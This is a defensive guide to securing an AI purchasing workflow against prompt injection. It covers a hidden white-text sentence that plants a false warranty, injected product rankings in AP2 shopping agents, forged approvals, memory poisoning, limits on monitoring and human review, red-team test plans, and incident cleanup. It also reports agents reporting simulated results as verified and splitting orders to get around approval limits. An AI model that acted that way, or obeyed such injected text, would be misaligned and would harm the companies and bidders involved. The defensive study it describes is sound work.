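The claim in the invoice email has no effect on the first request, because none of the rules uses the email's text. An honest supplier that had changed banks would also be refused until an employee had made the call. This is a false block, but a short delay does far less harm than paying 48,000 euros to a stranger.

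The second request fails because the rules apply to the amount the company would pay, not the price on the intake form. The omission therefore no longer avoids the second signature, but that signature comes only after the laptops have arrived, when the company may owe the full amount. To prevent this, the purchase order can state that 48,000 euros is the total including delivery. The software must also add up all invoices for the same purchase, or the supplier could send one for 48,000 euros and another for 3,000.

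The false warranty passes every rule. To the policy check, this request looks exactly like an honest one.

### What signed payment mandates prevent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an AI agent shop for a person, relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains how version 0.2 ties a payment to a particular shopping cart. The merchant signs the final checkout *C*, and software calculates its hash *H*(*C*), a short code that changes if anything in *C* changes. The purchase and payment mandates both contain this hash. If someone replaces *C* with a different checkout *C*′, *H*(*C*′) does not match the hash in the mandates and verification fails.

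The signatures therefore protect a cart after someone has signed for it, but the agent chooses what goes into the cart before that. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of the protocol, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first. The product ranked first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of the ten without it, and the resulting mandates were all valid.

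In six of the ten attacked trials, the product clearly conflicted with what the user wanted. In the other four, it partly fit the request, so the effect of the instruction was harder to judge. The study measured the ranking, not completed purchases, and the user still has to approve the cart in this version of the protocol. A person might notice the wrong shoes at that step, but the second signer of a laptop order would find it harder to notice a wrong warranty.

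Signatures also don't control what an agent may read. In another ten trials, Debi and colleagues played a dishonest user who asked for other customers' data, and the agent disclosed some of it in two trials. A purchasing agent therefore also needs limits on what it can read.

The first version also had gaps in what signatures are supposed to cover. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) points out that the protocol gave each mandate an expiry time but did not require the software to refuse a mandate that was reused before it expired. It also did not strictly require a check at the moment of payment that the money was going to the intended merchant. Companies that used the protocol had to add these checks themselves.

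Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against reuse. It also lets an agent buy while the user is away. The user signs a mandate with limits in advance, and the agent later signs for a particular cart with its own key. The other parties check that the cart is within the limits. This is like a company authorising its software to buy any suitable laptops for up to 50,000 euros. No person reviews the cart before payment, so an injected ranking could lead directly to a purchase if the product is within the limits.

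Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to version 0.2 and rate eight of them high in at least one type of installation. They demonstrated all eight on a test system they built because no complete public installation was available. They conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent used.

### A bad supplier that satisfies every rule

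The laptop order with the false warranty has a cleared supplier, a genuine approval, the right account and a matching invoice, but the company has still bought from the wrong bidder. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats the integrity of an agent's judgment as separate from the integrity of its instructions, data flow and tools, and finds that no existing defence covers all four. A policy check can limit what an agent does, but if all three bidders are permitted, choosing any of them passes the check.

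The company can replace some of this judgment with rules. It can hold the order until a program has checked the bid's three-year warranty claim against the manufacturer's register. It can also state the warranty in the purchase order, so that a bidder offering only two years has to object or accept terms it can't meet. Accepting them may give the company a claim against the bidder later. Neither measure would help if praise has raised a risk grade, because there is no register of correct grades to check it against.

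Rules can also limit the cost of a bad choice. If the policy check allows at most 50,000 euros per order and two orders a month without further review, a manipulated comparison stage can misdirect no more than 100,000 euros a month. A lower limit reduces the possible loss, but employees must review more legitimate purchases.

The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out letting the laptop workflow pay 48,000 euros by itself. The workflow could still read the bids and prepare the order, but a person who can see the original bid would have to approve the choice of supplier.

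## Arranging approval by a person or a reviewing model

A manager who sees only the intake form is no more likely than the approval model to notice the false three-year warranty. To catch the error, an approver needs information that didn't pass through intake, such as the page of the bid that states the warranty.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose intake wrongly records whether a bid meets the warranty requirement on 8% of forms, or 80 out of 1,000. A reviewer who reads only the forms would pass all 80. A reviewer who reads the bids and also errs 8% of the time would miss about six of them, provided the two sets of errors are independent.

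Two models' ordinary errors, like their failures under attack, are rarely independent. Let *p* be the first model's error rate, *r* the reviewer's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and higher if they tend to fall on the same cases. For a yes-or-no question, both models are wrong with probability

*pr* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *r*)).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation by having models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with those of leading models.

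The table applies these rates to the 1,000 forms.

| Reviewer | Wrong forms it passes (of 80) | Correct forms it questions (of 920) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the form | 80 | 0 |
| Leading model that reads the bid (8% errors, correlation 0.56) | 48 | 32 |
| Small model that reads the bid (34% errors, correlation 0.07) | 36 | 304 |
| Independent reviewer that reads the bid (8% errors) | 6 | 74 |

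The small model passes fewer wrong forms than the leading one, but it flags a third of the correct ones, and someone would have to check each of those. The figures are rough because the judges were choosing between two answers rather than reading a warranty, and nobody was attacking them. An injection could raise the correlation further if both models received the same hidden sentence.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. On the same test, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found more shared errors among more capable models. Even a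 different type of automated judge may not be independent, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two types.

### Giving a reviewing model its own evidence

A reviewing model does better if it works out the answer itself before seeing the earlier one. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that writes test questions from financial and legal documents. One model derives an answer, a second derives its own without seeing the first answer, and the system compares the two. To test what the second derivation adds, the researchers took 133 defects it had exposed and gave the faulty answers and the evidence to inspectors that used the same model. Two inspectors in succession found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. For the rest, they questioned the right item but misdescribed the problem.

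The comparison includes only defects that the second derivation had found, so it favours that method. But when the inspectors missed a defect, they had often passed an internally consistent answer even though the evidence also supported a different one. A form with a three-year warranty is internally consistent in the same way.

In the laptop purchase, a second model could fill in the form from the bid without seeing the first form, and a program could compare the two. The models should also read the bid in different ways. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts results from clinical trials, has one agent read the whole publication with its figures and another read only selected pages as text, then sends their disagreements to a person. For a bid, one model could read an image of each page and the other the extracted text. A sentence in white type would then reach only the model reading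 the text, and if it caused a false warranty entry, the program would find that the two forms differ.

The same principle applies to software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a reviewer start from the requirements and the finished work instead of the first agent's explanation. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), reviewing an agent's changes improved results by 21.2 percentage points, while reviewing the record of its work improved them by 13.2. When the process also required a visual inspection, the gap nearly closed, with improvements of 23.8 and 21.6 points.

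The reviewer must also be capable enough. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a mid-range reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any correct answers wrong. The weakest reviewer changed none of 100 answers and doubled token use.

A workflow can record evidence of an error and still fail if no stage has to act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. A model classified these runs and no person checked its work, so the counts are approximate, but they fit the low recovery rates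 in the ten-agent workflow described earlier. If the two readings of a bid differ, a program should hold the order instead of leaving the approval model to weigh the difference.

### Whether models trust other agents too much

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that all 18 models they tested complied at least once with a harmful request from another agent, compared with 17 when a user asked directly. This is weak evidence that models are more likely to comply with a request because it comes from an agent rather than a user, because the totals differ by only one model, a model counted as failing if it complied once in up to 18 attempts, and the receiving agent's job was to carry out the other agent's instructions.

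Newer tests suggest that a claim of authority matters more than whether the sender is an agent. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false claims that someone had approved an action, such as reimbursing an expense. When a false claim came with a signed approval from a delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was similar for true claims, so the signature did not help the models tell true claims from false ones.

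Showing who sent the claim, without giving the sender any authority, had no consistent effect across models. Claude never acted on the claim, whether or not the sender was shown, and Llama 4 Maverick almost always did. Nemotron acted on it 50% of the time when the sender was hidden and never when the sender was shown. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), one recent model mostly ignored what other agents had done, but a forged authorisation conflicted with its standing instructions.

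An approval model should therefore not see claims that someone has already approved the purchase. Removing them also avoids the false blocks that a forged approval caused in the four-agent test. The model should assess the bids before it sees the recommendation, because the later agents in the recall study only partly returned to their own judgment.

### People who see too many requests

People are prone to automation bias, which *Are You Sure?* (2026) defines as trusting an automated system's output too much and examining it too little. Repetition makes this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

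The largest measurement comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

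An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A tired approver therefore adds little protection to an automated check.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a buyer who must answer for 48,000 euros may look more closely. Other studies found better but still poor results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond its task (40.3%). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports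 of damaged files, mostly because users had let the agent act without asking.

A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that the requests are safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company shouldn't remove a check just because nobody has refused anything for months.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes before it starts work. This may be because plans need correcting more often than commands, but people may also think harder about one meaningful decision than about many small ones. For a purchase, this favours asking a person once about the choice of supplier rather than for permission at every stage.

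### Which purchases need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful order for these decisions. A program first refuses any action the rules forbid, then allows any they classify as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

The policy check for the laptop purchase already refuses payments to unknown accounts. It could also allow repeat orders below 1,000 euros from a supplier the company has cleared. A person would decide on first orders from a supplier, orders the company can't cancel, and bids for which the two readings differ. As with the other rules, the amount and the supplier's status must come from the company's records.

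### What the approval screen must show

An approval request can be misleading even when everything in it is true. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but several steps earlier an injection made the agent copy the full invoices into the file.

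One study tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, in email, document and procurement tasks.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
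| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts may have helped too, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests. Half of all the requests were malicious, so employees who rarely see a bad request may do worse.

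For the laptop purchase, the screen could contain the following.

| Item | Example | Where the program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | Warranty of at least three years | The signed purchase request |
| Source page | An image of the page that states the warranty | The bid |
| Changed or conflicting fields | First form: three years; second form: two | Both forms |
| Payee | Registered name, bank account and date of its last change | Payment records |
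| Provenance | Price from the bidder; account from the company | Stored labels |
| Combined effect | 48,000 euros now, 61,000 to this supplier in 90 days | Order records |
| Open points | Nobody has checked the certificate; the company can cancel until Friday | Records of checks and contract terms |

The source page is most useful for catching the false warranty, because the employee can read there that the bidder offers two years. The screen should show an image of the page, not a quotation the intake model chose.

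Ordinary software should assemble the screen from stored records. The best screen in the study used a record of what the agent had done, not the agent's description of it. A bidder may try to make a bad request look routine or urgent, so the headings and the summary should contain no text from the bid.

### How many requests one person can judge

None of these studies gives a limit for purchasing, but a company can start by estimating one from the time available. Suppose comparing the price, warranty and delivery terms with the source pages takes ten minutes, and an employee has two hours a day for approvals. The employee can check 12 purchases a day. If 30 arrive a day, either the queue grows by 18 a day or the employee spends only four minutes on each.

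Twelve may still be too many if the employee's attention fades before the two hours are up. The company can check by adding harmless test requests with a known error and comparing the share the employee catches at the beginning and end of a session. If the share drops, the company should shorten the sessions or send fewer purchases to review.

### When two people must sign

A second signature protects the company only to the extent that the second person checks the purchase independently. If each signer misses a quarter of bad purchases and their errors are independent, 6.25% get past both, compared with 25% if the second person signs whatever the first has signed. The second signer should therefore read the bid and decide before seeing the first signer's decision.

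Zhu and colleagues count how many signers an attacker would have to compromise to get a valid approval for a false claim. The attacker must compromise one signer if the rule requires a single signature, and two if it requires two. This count assumes that honest signers never sign an unsupported false claim, but two honest signers may do so if they both rely on the same intake form.

It makes sense to require two people to approve orders above the 50,000-euro limit, new or changed bank accounts, and any decision to override the policy check. A second signature on anything else would mostly add delay. A program should count the signatures, because a model may misjudge them. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims when the rule required two of three signers.

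### Purchases split to stay below the limit

A purchase of 51,000 euros needs two signatures, but orders for 26,000 and 25,000 euros need only one each. An employee may split an order to save time, and a bidder may offer the laptops in two lots. An agent could also split an order without any attacker involved. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way after someone denies a request, so an order stage that can't place one large order might place two small ones.

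The policy check can catch this by adding up related orders. Let *a* be the amount of the new order and *A* the total of related orders from the last 90 days. The purchase needs two signatures if

*a* + *A* > 50,000.

In the example, the first order goes out with one signature. The second order brings the total to 51,000 euros, so the program holds that order. To stop the first order as well, the program has to apply the limit to the purchase request. If an employee asks for 40 laptops, the program calculates the cost of all 40 before any order goes out.

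The definition of a related order matters more than the number of days. Orders to the same supplier are related, and so are orders to two suppliers for the same request. One owner may also trade under two names, so the program should compare registration numbers and bank accounts. It needs access to past orders to make these checks. In a separate test by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, a monitoring program detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 16 when it had no record of those steps.

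The rule will also hold some legitimate orders. A caterer that charges 5,000 euros a week passes the limit in the eleventh week. The company can have two people approve a yearly contract with a fixed total and let the program deduct each order from that total.

### Delay and protection

A review is worth its cost if it prevents a larger expected loss. Let *q* be the chance that a purchase is bad, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches a bad purchase, and *L* the loss if nobody catches it. The review saves *q* × *c* × *L* on average. Suppose a review costs 30 euros, 10 for ten minutes of an employee's time and 20 for a day's delay. If *q* is 1% and *c* is 75%, the review saves more than it costs when the possible loss is above 4,000 euros.

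The result depends heavily on *q*. If *q* is 0.04%, the chance per purchase calculated earlier from Opus 5's result in a general test, the possible loss would have to exceed 100,000 euros to justify a review on the risk of injection alone. A review may still be worthwhile for smaller losses because it also catches invented certificates and ordinary reading errors, which may be much more common than injections.

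A company can stop more bad purchases in the same working time by doing fewer, longer reviews. Suppose that ten of 1,000 purchases are bad. Answering five quick requests per purchase, at 16.3 seconds each, takes about 23 hours. An approver who refused requests at the rates Anthropic's testers did would catch about one bad purchase at best, and perhaps none after many requests. The same 23 hours allow 136 ten-minute reviews. If the rules send half of the bad purchases to review and the reviewer catches three-quarters of them, the company stops about four.

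That advantage comes from choosing the right purchases to review. If the company picked the 136 at random, it would catch only about one bad purchase, no better than with the quick requests. A few random reviews are still useful, because a bidder who learns the selection rules can keep its bid just outside them.

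## Testing the workflow and cleaning up after an injection

A company can attack a copy of its own workflow to find many weaknesses before a bidder does. The copy should use the same models, prompts and settings as the real workflow, but its order stage should connect to a dummy payment system.

### A test plan

The order of the steps matters, because each one shows where to look in the next.

| Step | What the testers do | What they record |
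|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace | Put a different canary in every outside source, with no instruction | Every stage where each canary appears |
| 2. Attack | Add a harmless instruction to each canary | The furthest point reached: seen, stored, read or acted on |
| 3. Repeat | Send the attacks through every channel and file type | A separate result for each combination |
| 4. Adapt | Let people who know the defences look for a way past them | Each method that worked and how long it took |
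| 5. Mislead | Insert false data and slanted text | The difference from a clean run |
| 6. Work | Run honest purchases, including awkward ones | Completed purchases and false blocks |

Testers first use canaries, which are unique markers, to check the map of the workflow. If a canary from a product review turns up in the order stage's input and the map shows no path between the two, the map is missing an arrow. In a field that accepts only digits, the testers can use an unusual number as the canary, such as a price of 47,813 euros.

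In the attack step, a run counts only if the model saw the canary. Otherwise a model that never opened the file, as happened in the canary study's PDF tests, would get a perfect score.

The number of combinations of file format and text location grows quickly. If bids arrive as PDFs, text documents and spreadsheets, and each can hold text in the body, in white type, in comments and in metadata, the testers have 12 combinations for bids alone. Testing each one 300 times takes 3,600 runs. They can start with 20 runs of each, or 240 runs, and save the longer tests for the combinations that lead to a payment.

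Testers who adapt their attacks should know the workflow's layout, because attacks tailored to a chain of agents worked far better when the attacker knew how the chain was laid out. They should also see the workflow's responses and be able to attack again after each fix. At least one should know purchasing well enough to write a convincing false offer.

#### False data and slanted text

Testing for a false warranty or a grade raised by praise requires pairs of runs, because a canary can't reveal either. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares the log of a clean run with the log of a run in which some documents contain altered information. For the laptop purchase, the testers could change a two-year warranty to three years, invent a certificate number, and forge an entry that looks like part of the company's own supplier file. They would then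 see whether each false value reaches the order or a check stops it.

Testing slanted text takes more runs because its effect is a shift in an average. If a bidder gets a low-risk grade about half the time, 50 runs with the praise and 50 without will reliably show only shifts larger than about 20 percentage points. Lowering that threshold to five points takes about 770 runs of each kind.

#### Honest purchases

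A workflow that refuses every order has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to include legitimate purchases. These should include one where a bidder offers two delivery dates and one where a supplier really has changed banks.

Suppose one version of the workflow stops every attack but blocks 40% of honest purchases, while another lets 1% of attacks through and blocks 5% of honest purchases. If ten of 1,000 purchases contain an attack, the stricter version blocks 396 honest purchases and the other blocks about 50. The stricter version prevents an average of 0.1 more successful attacks than the other. If an employee needs ten minutes to sort out each false block, the stricter version adds about 58 hours of work, which is worthwhile only if a successful attack would be very expensive.

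### What a clean result proves

If no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the true success rate may still be above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% upper bound of

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

The upper bound is 3.84 / 23.84, or 16.1%, for 20 runs and about 1.3% for 300 runs. The table shows how many successful attacks the company could expect in 1,000 purchases if the true rate were at the upper bound.

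| Clean runs | Upper bound | If all 1,000 purchases contain an attack | If ten of them do | Chance that one bidder succeeds in ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% | 161 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 37 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 13 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but 20 clean runs can't rule out a rate high enough that a persistent bidder would probably succeed.

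These bounds require independent runs. Running one attack 300 times measures that attack precisely but provides almost no information about others. Adaptive testers' results don't fit the formula either, because each attempt builds on the last, so it is better to report what the testers knew, how long they worked and what they found.

Even a test with 300 different attacks covers only attackers who resemble the test set. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and classified thousands of them by how they get a model to comply. Widely used agent benchmarks covered only some of these methods. Human attackers in an email competition favoured methods that the benchmarks underrepresented, and a bidder might too.

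A random sample from such a collection can also be too weak a test. In two competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis included, only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded. If a similar share worked against the laptop workflow, 20 randomly chosen attacks would all fail with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, even though thousands of the collected attacks would work.

### When to test again

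A workflow needs a new test when the software around the model changes, just as it does when the model changes. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, ran a memory program twice on the same data, changing one search setting between runs. In 39 of 81 combinations of model and scenario, the agent switched from safe to unsafe actions, and it never switched the other way.

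A component that makes one workflow safer can make another less safe. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious content in agents' memories and checked whether it later caused harm. In the agent program OpenClaw, replacing the built-in memory with a product called Mem0 lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. In Hermes, another agent program, the same change raised the rate from 34.8% to 48.7% with the model MiniMax-M3, so a company can't rely on a supplier's test of the memory product by itself.

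| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every route through that stage |
| New prompt, text-extraction program, memory program or search setting | Every channel it handles |
| New source, handoff field, tool or permission | The map first, then the new routes |
| New rule in the policy check | Honest purchases, forged approvals and attempts to avoid the rule |
| No known change | 20 runs of each important channel every month |

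The monthly test is meant to catch model changes that a supplier doesn't announce. If the attack success rate has risen from zero to 20%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 20 runs will succeed. If it has risen to only 2%, the chance is 33%, so the monthly test doesn't replace a full one.

### What to log

After an injection, investigators need to know which stages read the injected text and what each one did with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, explains that recovery depends on records that link sources, tools, memory and actions. The laptop workflow could keep the following log.

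| Record | Example | Use after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The original bid, its sender and the extracted text | Finding the white sentence |
| Handoff | The intake form, with the source page for each value | Tracing the false warranty back to the bid |
| Stored value | The old and new text of a supplier note, and what the stage had read before writing it | Restoring the old text |
| Read | The supplier check opened the note during the monitor purchase | Finding affected purchases |
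| Tool call | A request to pay 48,000 euros, with the account and the result | Stopping or recovering a payment |
| Rule | The version of the rule that allowed the payment and the facts it used | Finding a check that relied on bad data |
| Software | The model version, prompt and settings | Repeating the decision |

Many systems log what a program writes but not what it reads. Without a record of reads, the company could find the false supplier note but not the purchases that relied on it. If a stage received several documents and nobody knows which ones it used, the log should link its output to all of them. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) applies this cautious rule in a system for stopping errors that spread between agents.

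No stage should be able to change the log, and the company should keep it for at least as long as anyone can reuse a stored record. The log will also contain the injected text, so an investigator who wants an AI agent to summarise the log should use a quarantined reader. Otherwise, the injection may reach a new model with more permissions.

#### Warning signs and source tracing

Such records can help a company detect an attack while it happens or reconstruct it afterwards. In the canary study, Wang found that the wording of an attacked run moved clearly away from the task only at the harmful email. At the two steps before it, attacked and clean runs differed by 0.008 and 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. An alarm based on this measure could help only if it held the email before it went out.

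A classifier trained to detect attacks scored 0.85 on familiar types of attack, partly because it identified which model was running. On unfamiliar types it scored between 0.39 and 0.57, about the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Source tracing worked much better. Wang's program compared the words in each outgoing message with everything the agent had read earlier, and it reconstructed the injection's path in all 22 compromised runs, with no false matches. With only 22 runs, the true rate could be as low as 85%, based on the Wilson interval. His results list 49 successful text attacks, and he doesn't explain why he traced only 22.

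The tracing program ignored words shorter than four characters, so it could not have traced a warranty entry containing only the digit 3. A purchasing workflow should therefore record the source of each value when it enters the form instead of inferring it later from the wording.

A simpler alarm may also help. A program can count the orders, payments and emails for each purchase and hold any that exceed the expected number. Compromised runs with GPT-4o-mini sent an average of 1.26 reports, compared with 0.57 in clean runs.

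### Cleaning up after the laptop purchase

Suppose an employee files the warranty papers for the laptops and notices that they cover two years instead of three. She checks the bid and finds the white sentence. By then, the supplier check has stored a note that this bidder passed every check, and the workflow has used that note in other purchases. *AIR* (2026) describes its method as the first incident response framework for AI agents, so companies have little established practice to follow.

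#### Stop payments

The company should first hold all orders and payments to this bidder and block further changes to the supplier file. If it doesn't yet know which other purchases are affected, it may have to hold every payment for a few hours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends starting in a similar way, by cancelling the agents' credentials, blocking their outside connections and making shared storage read-only. Investigators should also copy the logs and stored records before anyone repairs them.

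Blocking the original bid isn't enough once other stages have used it. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home system where a faulty schedule had entered an assistant's memory and caused it to send wrong commands to a lamp. When they blocked the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant had started using it, an average of 13 wrong commands still went through, the same number as when they did nothing. Blocking every device stopped the wrong commands, but also stopped an unrelated program that should have sent ten commands. When Zhan and colleagues used a log of what each agent had read, they stopped all the wrong commands and kept all ten good ones.

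The assistant still gave no correct answers in those runs, because stopping the damage had not repaired its memory. The test also assumed that the alert had identified the right source. In the laptop case, the company should release held payments only after it has traced the problem to the bid and found no other source.

An employee should also ask the bank about any payment request that timed out, because the request may already have taken effect (*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, 2026).

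#### Find every affected purchase

The investigators now follow the arrows forward, using the log instead of the map because the log shows what actually happened. Let *A*₀ contain the bid with the white sentence. At each step, they add everything that used an affected item:

*A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ ∪ {*y* : *y* used some *x* in *A*ₖ after *x* became affected}.

They stop when a step adds nothing new. The time condition matters because a purchase that read the supplier's record in January can't have relied on a note written in March.

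Suppose the log shows that the workflow read the note during 12 later purchases. During one of them, the supplier check wrote a second note praising the bidder's clean record, and the workflow read only that second note during three more purchases. Including the laptop purchase, 16 purchases need review. Searching only for the original note would have missed three of them.

*Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) gives a small example of the same procedure with false data. Someone had swapped two labels in a table, and all seven steps of a scientific workflow passed their checks anyway. When a correction arrived, the system flagged the table and the six results derived from it, and chose to recalculate them.

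#### Restore the stored values

Restarting the models or clearing their conversations leaves the false notes in the supplier file. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes the same point about any change an agent has already written to an outside system.

Marking the notes as invalid may not help either. Shen and colleagues gave agents an old company policy marked as revoked, along with the policy that replaced it. Two memory systems still returned the revoked policy, one of them only after a change of settings, and agents using these systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When a program removed revoked records before the model saw them, the agents took no unsafe actions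 in 1,620 trials. The old policy came from the company, not an attacker, but a false supplier note could stay in use in the same way.

Agents that clean their own poisoned memories can delete good records as well as bad ones. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to do this, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they did so without losing any required good records in only 56.1%. If the supplier check cleaned its own file, it might delete the correct delivery history along with the false note.

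After an injection, choosing which records to delete by their recorded source works better than choosing by their wording. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven clean-up methods on a scale where both doing nothing and deleting everything score zero. Deleting records by source scored highest, at 0.64, while a program that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. The same developers made the tool and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. When a record mixed a malicious instruction with a true fact, no automatic method could remove the instruction without losing the fact.

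For the laptop purchase, an employee can restore the supplier's record to the last version saved before the bid arrived. The employee can then add back later changes that have a separate source, such as a new delivery address the company confirmed by phone. Restoring the whole file from a backup would be quicker but would erase correct updates for every other supplier.

The employee should also look for copies in summaries, search indexes and the memories of other assistants. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a record may survive even if an ordinary search no longer finds it. Complete deletion usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the bad entry and repeating the search replaced more than 90% of the poisoned answers with clean ones.

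The company shouldn't let an AI agent reverse payments during the clean-up. Someone could send a false alarm claiming that a correct payment went to a closed account. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) includes a test of this kind that records whether a falsely accused agent reverses a valid transfer and sends the money to an unverified account. Corrections should go through the same policy check as ordinary payments.

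#### Repeat the decisions

The company can now repeat each affected decision without the hidden sentence and the false notes, using the method described earlier for measuring a source's influence. These runs must not have access to the real order and payment systems, or they could buy the laptops again.

Cleanup doesn't have to repeat every stage. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the steps that used a changed value and reruns only those. It made 41% to 56% fewer model calls than starting over, and its results matched those of a full restart in all 15,939 test runs. The tests used ordinary corrections, not attacks. When the system lacked detailed records of what each step had read, it started again from the beginning, which is also the safe choice for a purchase with an incomplete log.

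In the laptop purchase, the new run starts with the intake form for the dishonest bid. The other two forms can stay if intake read each bid in a separate session. Otherwise, intake must process all three bids again. The new form lists a two-year warranty, so the dishonest bidder no longer meets the mandatory requirement and another bidder wins.

The company should run the supplier check and the comparison several times for each of the 15 later purchases. Suppose the supplier that usually wins changes in seven of them. Two of these orders are still open, so the company can cancel them if the contracts allow. The goods from the other five have arrived, and an employee must decide whether to return them, claim compensation or keep them.

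#### Tell the affected bidders

The company should tell the bidders that lost the laptop order and the seven later ones that an error affected the evaluation, and explain how it will respond. If the logs show that a stage revealed a bidder's prices to a competitor, the company should tell that bidder too. Public bodies often have legal duties to bidders, so they should get legal advice before they cancel or repeat an award.

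The company should also ask the winning bidder for an explanation before accusing it of fraud. The white sentence may have come from someone who had taken over the bidder's mailbox, or from a document the bidder received from the manufacturer. In the meantime, the company shouldn't describe exactly how it found the text, because a dishonest bidder could use that information in its next attempt.

#### Return to normal service

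Before the workflow can pay again, the testers should add the white sentence to their test set and repeat the canary tests on every route it took. They should add a separate test with the false warranty in visible text. The company can then restore permissions one at a time, starting with the right to read bids and ending with the right to pay.
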